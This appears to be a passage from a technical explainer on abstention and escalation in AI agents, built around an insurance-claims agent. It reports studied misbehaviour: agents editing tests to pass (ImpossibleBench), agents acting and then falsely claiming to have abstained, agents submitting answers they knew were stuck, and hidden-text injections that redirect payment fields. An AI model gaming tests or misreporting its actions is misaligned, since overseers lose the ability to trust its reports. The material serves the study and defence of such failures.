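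| Feasible mass before blocking | It adds up the probabilities of the allowed tokens before the mask applies | Builders who can see the unmasked probabilities | It also falls when the model prefers another format |
| Agreement across samples | It runs the claim many times and counts the results | Anyone who can pay for the extra runs | A consistent mistake looks like certainty |
| Internal state | It scores the numbers the model computes while reading the claim | Builders with access to the model's weights | The score may track harm and miss doubt |

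### A forced choice that looks confident

Token probabilities after blocking are a convenient measure because the decoder already computes them. Suppose that, for one claim, the model gives a probability of 0.96 to words that begin declining to answer, 0.039 to `approve` and 0.001 to `reject`. The original grammar allows only `approve` and `reject`, so the feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed outputs, is 0.04.

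| First word | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Any word that begins a decline | 0.96 | 0 |
| approve | 0.039 | 0.975 |
| reject | 0.001 | 0.025 |

After blocking, `approve` has a probability of 0.975, which passes the threshold of 0.93, so the software pays a claim that the model would almost always have declined to decide. The check has to use the distribution before blocking, where `approve` has a probability of 0.039, far below the threshold.

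Adding `refer` to the grammar doesn't solve this if the model rarely uses that word to decline. A builder who relies on a provider's probabilities should therefore find out whether the provider computes them before or after applying the mask. One test is to send a claim that the model declines to decide when it can answer in prose, with a schema that allows only `approve` and `reject`. If the probabilities of the two commands add up to one, the provider computes them after applying the mask.

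Letting the model write a draft before the command can make the probabilities misleading in a different way. In Reddy and colleagues' equation example, the model gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.46 under the mask, and gave the right answer a probability of nearly 1 after a draft. The probability after a draft mostly measures how likely the model is to copy the draft's conclusion, so it would probably be just as high if the draft had misread the invoice.

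### What low feasible mass can mean

The software could refer any claim with a low feasible mass. That would catch the example above, but also claims that the model would approve, where the mass is low only because the model is likely to respond in prose.

Lee measured the masked mass, which is the probability that the grammar removes, or one minus the feasible mass. Lee used the first token of a run without a mask and counted only the most likely tokens, so the result is a lower bound on the masked mass. A builder whose provider returns only a short list of tokens also can't measure it exactly. If the listed forbidden words total 0.92 and `approve` has 0.039, the remaining 0.041 could belong to allowed or forbidden tokens, so the feasible mass is between 0.039 and 0.08.

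In the two larger models, but not the smallest, a higher masked mass predicted that the grammar would turn a correct "None" into a wrong tool choice. In an exploratory analysis added after the results were in, Lee estimated a breakpoint at a masked mass of 0.48 (interval 0.32 to 0.52). Masked mass did not predict how much the mask hurt a given request below that point, but predicted it strongly above.

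An insurer shouldn't adopt 0.48 as its threshold, because the mask could do serious damage well below that breakpoint. Lee's more detailed figures cover requests that the model had correctly declined in both languages before the mask was applied. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, when the masked mass was between 0.20 and 0.33, the mask broke 62% of those correct answers in English and 22% in Korean, so the same masked mass indicated different levels of risk in the two languages.

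The chat format causes a bigger problem. When Lee sent the same prompts in that format instead of as plain text, the median masked mass rose to between 0.85 and 1.00 in every combination of model and language. The models tended to begin by repeating the cue "tool:", which the grammar forbids as a first token. An alarm based on masked mass would have gone off on most requests, even though the two larger models declined more accurately in this format.

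The insurer can check for this by logging the feasible mass on a few hundred ordinary claims. If those claims usually score 0.9, a score of 0.04 is unusual enough to investigate. If they also score 0.04, the signal is useless until the builder changes the prompt in a way that makes commands more likely. The software could also measure later in the output. With a JSON schema, it could wait until the decoder has forced the opening brackets and then read the probabilities for the command's name. That removes most of the preference for prose, but it may also miss a refusal, which the model would have begun before the first bracket. Running the model separately for about ten tokens without a mask may be more informative, since "I can't determine" and "I recommend paying" differ by the second word.

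### Asking for a number

A confidence field works with any provider. The builder adds a required number to the schema, and the software compares it with the threshold. The number is often wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured four models' calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The error was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. The comparison favours token probabilities because the researchers had already corrected them against known answers. Even so, an average gap of 0.16 is far too large for a threshold of 0.93.

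Stated confidence still carries information. In the same study, it helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the corrected token probabilities. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often useful, but that the models mostly failed to act on it and kept answering when mistakes carried a high penalty. Applying the best threshold to their stated confidence afterwards would have avoided large losses. *I-CALM* (2026) similarly treats stated confidence as a practical signal, without assuming that it faithfully reports what the model believes.

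The insurer can correct the number with past claims. If the agent stated 0.95 on 200 claims and handlers later found 170 of its decisions right, the software should read 0.95 as 0.85 and refer the next such claim. Moon's results suggest that the correction may not carry over to other kinds of claim, such as from car repairs to ransomware. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, took the probability of "yes", corrected it against known answers and applied the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this clearly beat letting the models choose to abstain. When Moon made the correction on one set of questions and used it on another, the method did worse than the models' own choices at a threshold of 0.75.

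The schema can also distort the reported probability. If the grammar requires a number, a model that would have written "I can't tell" has to give one anyway, so the field should also accept "unknown". The field should come before the command, as a status field should, and a name such as "probability_invoice_is_genuine" would direct the model to the evidence.

### Running the claim again

Measuring agreement across samples requires no special access to the model. But repeated runs under the grammar only estimate the model's probabilities after the grammar has blocked disallowed output, so the runs have to let the model decline, either in prose or through a `refer` command that it actually uses.

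Twenty runs are also too few for a strict threshold, because a model that approves a claim 90% of the time will approve it in all 20 runs about 12% of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tested a version of this method on robots that chose among possible next steps. They ran the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted its choices. In some situations the model never chose the right step, so the method gave that step a probability of zero. Similarly, if a claims model misread a blurred 7 as a 1 in every run, the method would show no uncertainty about the digit.

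### Reading the model's internal state

A builder who runs an open model can measure its activations. Gupta and colleagues scored requests by their activations along a direction derived from harmful and harmless chat requests, much as Rodríguez and colleagues did. Among harmful requests sent with tools, a low score predicted an unsafe call with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86 across five models. AUC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

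A monitor with an AUC of 0.8 is good enough to be useful but raises many false alarms. With that AUC, a threshold can catch about 70% of unsafe calls while flagging 25% of everything else. If 10 of 1,000 claims would lead to an unsafe call, the insurer would review 7 of those and about 248 others. At 40 per review, the false alarms would cost about 9,900, while the insurer would save 14,000 if reviewers caught all seven mistakes. If only 5 claims in 1,000 would lead to an unsafe call, the monitor would lose money.

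The same direction works poorly for controlling the models. Gupta and colleagues added it to the models' activations to make refusal more likely. In Mistral and Llama, the strength that eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87% to 90% of harmless ones. In Qwen3, the greatest strength that kept the output coherent cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but also reduced tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. A monitor that sends suspicious claims to a person doesn't change the model's behaviour, and each of its mistakes leads to one unnecessary review.

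This direction also comes from harmful requests, so it might flag the manager's improper instruction, but there is no obvious reason it would respond to a blurred invoice. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), which protects agents that operate mobile phones, instead uses a detector trained for the actions it is meant to catch. A second model reads the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action, and a small trained layer turns that model's internal state into a risk score between 0 and 1. Because the score comes from the second model, the method also suits an agent whose weights the builder can't see. An insurer could train such a detector on past commands that handlers had marked right or wrong, though it would still have to decide which score is too high.

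### Setting the threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold on a model's scores, which don't have to be accurate probabilities. Ren and colleagues applied it in 2023 to a robot planner called KnowNo. If the planner is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal and a plastic bowl are on the counter, it has a language model propose four next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then reads the probability the model gives each option and keeps those above the threshold. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person.

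The claims agent could use the same rule with its three commands. Here is the calculation with nine past claims and an allowed failure rate, ε, of 20%:

1. For each past claim, take the probability the agent gave to the right command and subtract it from 1. Sorted, the nine scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.65 and 0.80.
2. Compute (9 + 1) × (1 − 0.20) = 8, rounding up if necessary, and take the eighth score, 0.65.
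3. For a new claim, keep every command with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

| approve | reject | refer | Commands kept | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | approve | Pays the claim |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | approve, reject | Refers the claim |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | None | Refers the claim |

If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions relative to the nine old scores. It is therefore at or below the eighth score at least 80% of the time, and in those cases the software keeps the right command.

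KnowNo used 400 past examples. In a test with a robot in an office kitchen and a target of 85%, it chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help on 67% of tasks. Without help, it chose the right plan 62% of the time. GPT-3.5 gave worse probabilities because it favoured the last two options whatever they were. The planner still met its target with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help 86% of the time. Bad scores thus mean more reviews for the insurer, but the average guarantee still holds.

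The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which is false when forgers change their methods, and that the person always gives the right answer, which is false when reviewers err 5% of the time. The guarantee also limits only the failure rate across all claims, which is weaker than the cost rule requires. With ε at 7%, the method permits 70 failures in 1,000 claims. If the agent acts on only 350 of those claims, all 70 failures could be among them, and a fifth of its commands would be wrong.

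Feng and colleagues use a related method, conformal risk control, to limit harmful actions directly. For n past actions with known outcomes, they choose the highest risk threshold τ for which

(harmful actions with a score of at most τ + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the harm budget. With 199 past commands and a budget of 2%, the threshold can let through at most three harmful ones. Feng and colleagues describe a budget of 1% as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, on average. But their formula counts every proposed action, including those the system stops. If it stops half of them, the rate among those it carries out could be twice the budget.

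An average failure rate can also hide failures in one part of a command. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes a field in a tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that set an action's destination made up about 12% of all fields in the tests. A 1% limit on the average over all fields therefore allows a failure rate of about 8% in destination fields, if all the failures occur there. On one benchmark, a system with a 10% limit on the average kept it at 2.9% but let through every attacked destination field.

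They solve this by setting a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% budget for destination fields, failures fell to between 0% and 0.3% across six models. But this left the agents with utility scores of only 9.4% to 14.9%, even with a detector that had access to the attackers' text.

Separate thresholds also need enough examples of each type. With n past examples, the smallest budget the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% budget needs at least 99. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing passwords and other credentials, so they had to pool such rare types with other high-risk fields. An insurer with 12 past ransomware claims could not guarantee a budget below 7.7% for that type, and should send new ransomware claims to a person until it has more examples.

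## Abstaining and escalating in the middle of a task

So far, the claims agent has read a complete file and written one command. Many agents make a series of tool calls instead. Suppose the insurer lets the claims agent open documents one at a time with read(claim, document) and pay a claim in parts. Claim 4417 now includes a towing bill for 180 as well as the suspicious repair invoice for 1,280. The agent opens the towing bill, finds nothing wrong and pays it. Then it opens the repair invoice.

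The agent can still write refer(4417, invoice_unclear), but the insurer has already paid out the 180. If the customer forged the repair invoice, the towing bill may be forged too. If the agent had opened both documents first, it could have referred the claim before paying anything.

### What earlier steps change

An agent may discover a reason to stop only after it has started work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured information in programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a person about it. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A filter that reads a request before work begins would probably miss most such gaps, so the agent needs a way to decline at every step. In *Knowing When to Ask for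 Help*, Shaikh (2026) proves that the best threshold for handing over changes with time in a simplified model of an agent that keeps updating its estimate of success.

Finding a reason to abstain late in a task does more damage if the agent has already done something it can't undo. Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook a seat on the next one. Some cancelled first and then found no suitable seat, which left the traveller without a flight.

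Their benchmark sorts tools into three kinds, depending on whether they look something up, check something, or change something. A builder can use the same categories to control the order of work. For instance, the grammar could leave out `approve` and `reject` until the agent has opened every document in the file. Under that rule, the agent would have seen the repair invoice before it paid for the towing. The rule can't cover evidence that doesn't exist until the insurer acts, such as an engineer's report on the car, which requires the insurer to order and pay for an inspection.

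Stopping also leaves in place whatever the agent has already done. According to *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026), if each transaction either completes or has no effect, a stop leaves exactly the transactions that completed before it. For claim 4417, that is one payment of 180, and someone has to decide whether to let it stand. If they reverse it, the log should show both the payment and the recovery. The draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues requires this, since its rollback command adds a correcting entry and never deletes the original.

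### Specifying abstain, ask and escalate

An "abstain" command is useful only once the builder has decided when the agent may call it, what stops when it does, who is notified and what happens if nobody responds. Here is one possible specification for the claims desk.

| | Abstain | Ask | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agent may use it | It has no grounds for any command and knows of no question that would settle the matter | One particular detail is missing, and someone can supply it | The decision needs judgement or authority that the agent lacks |
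| What the software freezes | All payments and rejections on the claim; the agent's run ends | Any command that depends on the detail; the agent may keep reading | All payments and rejections on the claim |
| Who hears about it | The general claims queue | The person who has the detail, usually the customer | A particular role, such as the fraud team |
| If nobody answers in time | The team leader gets the claim | The customer gets one reminder, and then a handler gets the claim | The next person with the same authority gets the claim |

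In all three cases, the usual default is that the claim stays open and unpaid, since silence should never lead to a rejection.

`refer` can cover both abstaining and escalating, because its reason code can determine which procedure starts. The code `no_command_fits` would start the procedure for abstaining, while `invoice_unclear`, `over_limit` and `improper_instruction` would start the one for escalating. Asking needs a small addition to the grammar, because `detail_missing` doesn't identify the missing detail. The insurer could add `ask(claim, detail)`, with a fixed list of details that includes `accident_date` and `original_invoice`.

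The payment software has to enforce the freeze, because even with the agent stopped, a second agent or an overnight payment run could settle the claim while the fraud team is examining it. When the team answers, perhaps three days later, the software should start a new agent run with the current file. If it resumed the old run where the agent stopped, the agent might act on a policy that had since lapsed.

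On claim 4417, the agent writes refer(4417, invoice_unclear), and the software turns that into a message to the fraud team:

```
{ "status": "stopped_undecided",
  "claim": "4417",
  "reason": "invoice_unclear",
  "opened": ["towing_bill", "repair_invoice"],
  "already_done": [{ "command": "approve", "amount": "180" }],
  "frozen": ["approve", "reject"],
  "assigned_to": "fraud_team",
  "answers": ["genuine", "forged", "request_original"],
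  "reply_by": "2026-12-09T17:00Z",
  "if_no_reply": "fraud_team_leader",
  "until_reply": "hold_open",
  "customer_notice": "under_review" }
```

Every value is a code, a number or a date, so the grammar's ban on free text does little harm here. The model supplied only the claim number and the reason. The software took everything else from its own log and settings, so the model can't misreport what it has already paid. The message leaves out what looks wrong with the invoice, but a handler who opens the two listed documents will probably see that the total doesn't match the items.

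### How often agents stop when they should

The largest direct test of this is AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one task in each pair. The other task has a single change to the request, the tools or the environment that gives the agent a reason not to act. In one pair, a file is labeled as the 2024 version of a policy while the official registry lists 2025.

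An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Among 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired accuracy at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and GPT-4o had the worst at 33.0%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have abstained. Much stronger models have come out since the test, but being better at tasks may not make them better at abstaining. Within each model, success at the first version of a pair was almost unrelated to success at the second.

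Average paired accuracy was 67% when a necessary tool was missing but only 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted. The invoice in claim 4417 has conflicting evidence because its total doesn't match its items, so the claim is close to the hardest kind of case in the benchmark.

Forcing the agent to read everything before it pays would only partly help. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures to abstain came after a tool had returned that information. The agents also weren't clearly more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved such an action and 61.8% of those that asked only for a report or analysis.

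Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have abstained into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Nearest equivalent on claim 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Proper abstention: the agent withheld the action and said so | 59.9% | The agent refers the claim and pays nothing for the repair |
| Silent halt: it withheld the action without saying so | 17.8% | The run ends, and nobody learns that the claim is undecided |
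| No abstention: it went ahead | 19.7% | The agent pays 1,280 |
| It acted and then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% | The agent pays 1,280 and then refers the claim |

These agents could write free text, and a judging model read their final messages. A separate program checked whether they had taken the critical action. That check works just as well for an agent under a grammar, because it needs only the record of commands. The 19.7% figure probably still applies too, because an agent that detects no reason to stop won't use `refer`, even if the builder makes it easy to use.

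The 59.9% is harder to apply to the claims agent. It includes many agents that explained themselves in prose, and some of those might pick `approve` once a mask blocked the explanation, as Lee's small models sometimes did. The silent halts couldn't happen under a grammar that requires a command at every step. Some would become referrals and others payments, in a proportion that can't be determined from the benchmark. About half of the tasks also asked only for a report or analysis, so the agent's text was the whole output, and the claims agent has no tasks like that.

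The last outcome, in which the model acts and then claims to have abstained, is rare but the most dangerous, because the user believes that nothing has happened. A grammar that allows only one command prevents this within a single step, but the claims agent can still pay in one step and refer in a later one, so the message needs the "already_done" field. In the benchmark, GPT-5.1 acted and then claimed to have abstained in about one in ten of the runs where it should have withheld a state-changing action.

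### Decline actions already in use

Test designers have given agents fixed commands for declining since at least 2024, and the results depend heavily on what the command does.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. It added the special actions WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last of which is for tasks the agent judges infeasible. Of the 369 tasks, 30 were impossible because they asked for features that the software had dropped or never had. On those, an agent earned credit only by choosing FAIL. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) still uses the action, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write [INFEASIBLE], which the test software converts into FAIL. A grammar could include that word as easily as any other command. But FAIL gives no reason and isn't sent to anyone, so it resembles the "abstain" column above without the claims queue.

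Agents that have an action for stopping may not recognise when to use it. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several models had solved, removed a tool that every successful attempt had used, and told nine models to answer STOP if a task was no longer feasible. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of these tasks and the smallest Qwen3.5 model on 73.9%. When one agent planned the work and another carried it out, the average rate of wrongly continuing across models fell from 54.6% to 17.5%. An agent that never stops can waste a lot of time. In *Just Do It!?*, an agent asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago sorted the results by date and scrolled without end.

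Customer-service agents usually escalate by transferring the conversation. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave agents written policies for an online shop and an airline. Under both policies, the agent must transfer the customer to a person "if and only if" its actions can't handle the request. The airline agent must refuse requests that break the rules, and both agents must get the customer's explicit consent before changing the database. The transfer rule doesn't cover requests that an agent can carry out but has doubts about. For example, an agent that could issue a refund but suspected the receipt was forged would have no instruction to transfer the customer.

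*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) includes a command that lets the agent leave a task it can't complete honestly. The study changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The prompt told agents to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, but the software kept returning failure messages and requiring further attempts. When the tests directly contradicted the specification, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks and o3 on 49%.

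The researchers then let agents submit the string flag_for_human_intervention, which ended the run immediately. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, with a relatively small loss on ordinary tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much weaker. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models seems to have been forced, since it largely disappeared once they could ask for a human. Because the flag is a single fixed string, this result should transfer to a grammar better than most.

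Trinh and colleagues' tool for asking a person requires more skill, because the agent has to work out what to ask. Each of their 300 tasks had three to five gaps, and an agent had to resolve all of them to succeed. A smaller model played the person and gave the missing information only when a question addressed one of the gaps. With complete information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, they solved 1% to 39%.

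GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found far more of them, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. These agents wrote their questions in their own words. An agent limited to ask(claim, detail) would have an easier choice when the builder had foreseen the gap, but would have no way to describe a gap the builder had not foreseen.

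### A check before the command runs

All of these actions depend on the model choosing them. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian instead put a checkpoint between the model and its tools. When the model calls a tool, the software runs three checks in order:

1. It verifies that every required field is present.
2. It checks the current state of the system, with up to five retries half a second apart.
3. For a serious commitment, a separate model decides whether the user has explicitly authorised it.

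If a check fails, the software blocks the call, records the unmet condition and starts the recovery step for it, which may be a question, a further check or a handoff. Because the checkpoint is outside the model, it works even when the grammar allows only `approve` and `reject`.

Across seven models, the checkpoint stopped 87.5% to 90.8% of 120 hazardous actions and let through 75% to 91.7% of 24 authorised ones. The second range is rough because the sample is so small. Putting the policy in the prompt instead had unpredictable effects. With the policy added, GPT-4o went from completing 19 of the 24 authorised tasks to completing one, while GPT-5.4-mini went from 17 to 19.

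A grammar makes the first check almost useless because it forces the model to fill in every required field. If the accident date is missing, the model invents one and the check passes. The insurer's software should instead compare each value with the customer's file. The third check would catch a payment above the agent's limit if the guard had been given the limit. Claim 4417 would pass the first and third checks, because the command is complete and the agent has authority to pay 1,280. Only a check written for the second step that adds up the items on the invoice would catch it.

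### Too many referrals and too little reading

The checkpoint, `refer` and `ask` all send work to people, and an agent can send far too much of it. *XYEval* (2026) gives an example from the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A customer demands compensation for a completed flight, and the agent finds that policy forbids it and correctly declines. When the customer then insists on a supervisor, the agent transfers the call, which *XYEval* treats as giving in to pressure. It isn't always so clear that a transfer is wrong, since Yao and colleagues' original airline policy requires one when a customer wants to cancel a partly used trip.

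One remedy is to separate the request for a handoff from the decision to make one. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that uses the model's signals to propose an escalation, and fixed rules that take account of the conversation so far to decide whether it happens. At the claims desk, software can verify several of the reason codes, for example by checking `over_limit` against the amount claimed and `report_due` against the list of reports on order. It can't verify `invoice_unclear`. If the rules overturn a referral, they also need to leave the agent an option besides `approve` and `reject`, because running it again with only those two brings back the forced action.

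Training can also make referrals more selective. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a further reward for the share of gaps it resolved. Without that further reward, asking a question raises the expected score when the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had apparently learned a general skill in asking questions.

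Even well-chosen referrals can overwhelm the people who receive them. Suppose a handler has 480 minutes a day and a careful review takes 12, so the handler can do 40. If the agent sends 60, the queue grows by 20 a day, and after ten working days a new referral waits a week. The handler can keep up only by cutting each review to eight minutes.

Hurried reviews change which claims the agent should refer. Under the earlier cost rule, the agent should refer claim 4417 to careful handlers, who are wrong 5% of the time, when its own chance of error is above about 9%. If rushing raises the handlers' error rate to 20%, the threshold rises to about 24%, ignoring the time saved by faster reviews. An agent that is 85% sure should therefore refer the claim to a careful handler but decide it alone if the handler is rushing. When the queue is too long, the insurer can refer fewer claims or hire more handlers,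 but it can't assume that each extra referral makes errors less likely.

Handlers may also approve without reading when the queue is short. Shahid and colleagues say their protocol cannot prevent this. The design of the question can make it harder, though. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that an approval request state the specific action and its key details, because people click through vague warnings. The insurer could also require the handler to enter the invoice's correct total, which is impossible without opening the invoice. It could place a few known forgeries in the queue each month and count how many the handlers catch. That would give the insurer a measured error rate to replace the 5% assumed here.

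### When waiting does the harm

Freezing a claim is safe only if waiting does less harm than acting. If the customer on claim 4417 spends 20 a day on a hire car and a review takes five days, the delay adds 100 to the cost of the referral. If handlers make no mistakes, the agent should then refer the claim only when its own chance of error is above about 12%, rather than about 4%.

Some claims can't wait five days. A customer with a burst pipe needs a plumber within the hour, because every hour of delay ruins more of the floor. If the agent refers the claim at nine in the evening and the default is to hold it until morning, the overnight delay causes most of the damage.

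The insurer could choose a different default for such claims by authorising the software to pay up to 200 for emergency work whenever the agent refers a burst pipe and nobody answers within 20 minutes. This payment leaves the claim open for a person to decide, unlike a half payment used to express doubt. If the claim is invalid, the insurer loses 200 at most, whereas nobody can undo the damage to the floor. The deadline should depend on when the harm begins, not on office hours, and an urgent referral should go to someone on duty.

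This doesn't work if both acting and waiting may cause serious, irreversible harm. A builder who expects many such cases should have a person on duty throughout or keep the agent away from those tasks.

### Tests that reward doing nothing

Benchmarks can credit an agent for refusing when it has done nothing at all. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. In some tasks, the right response is to refuse a request, so an unchanged database counts as correct.

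Other tests also reward agents that always abstain. An agent that chose FAIL on every OSWorld task would be right on the 30 impossible ones and score 8.1%. In the original results, 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input scored lower. An agent that always answered STOP would get a perfect zero on Cheng and colleagues' rate of wrongly continuing, so that rate means little without the agent's success rate on feasible tasks.

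Liu and colleagues' pairs solve this problem, since doing nothing fails half of every pair. Trinh and colleagues solve it for questions by combining the share of gaps an agent asks about (recall) with the share of its questions that are relevant (precision):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, and scores 14.5%.

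Tests can also penalize agents that stop for good reason. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders for web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card details. Even paired accuracy treats a needless refusal and a harmful action as equally bad. An insurer that builds pairs from its own claims can instead score each error by its cost.
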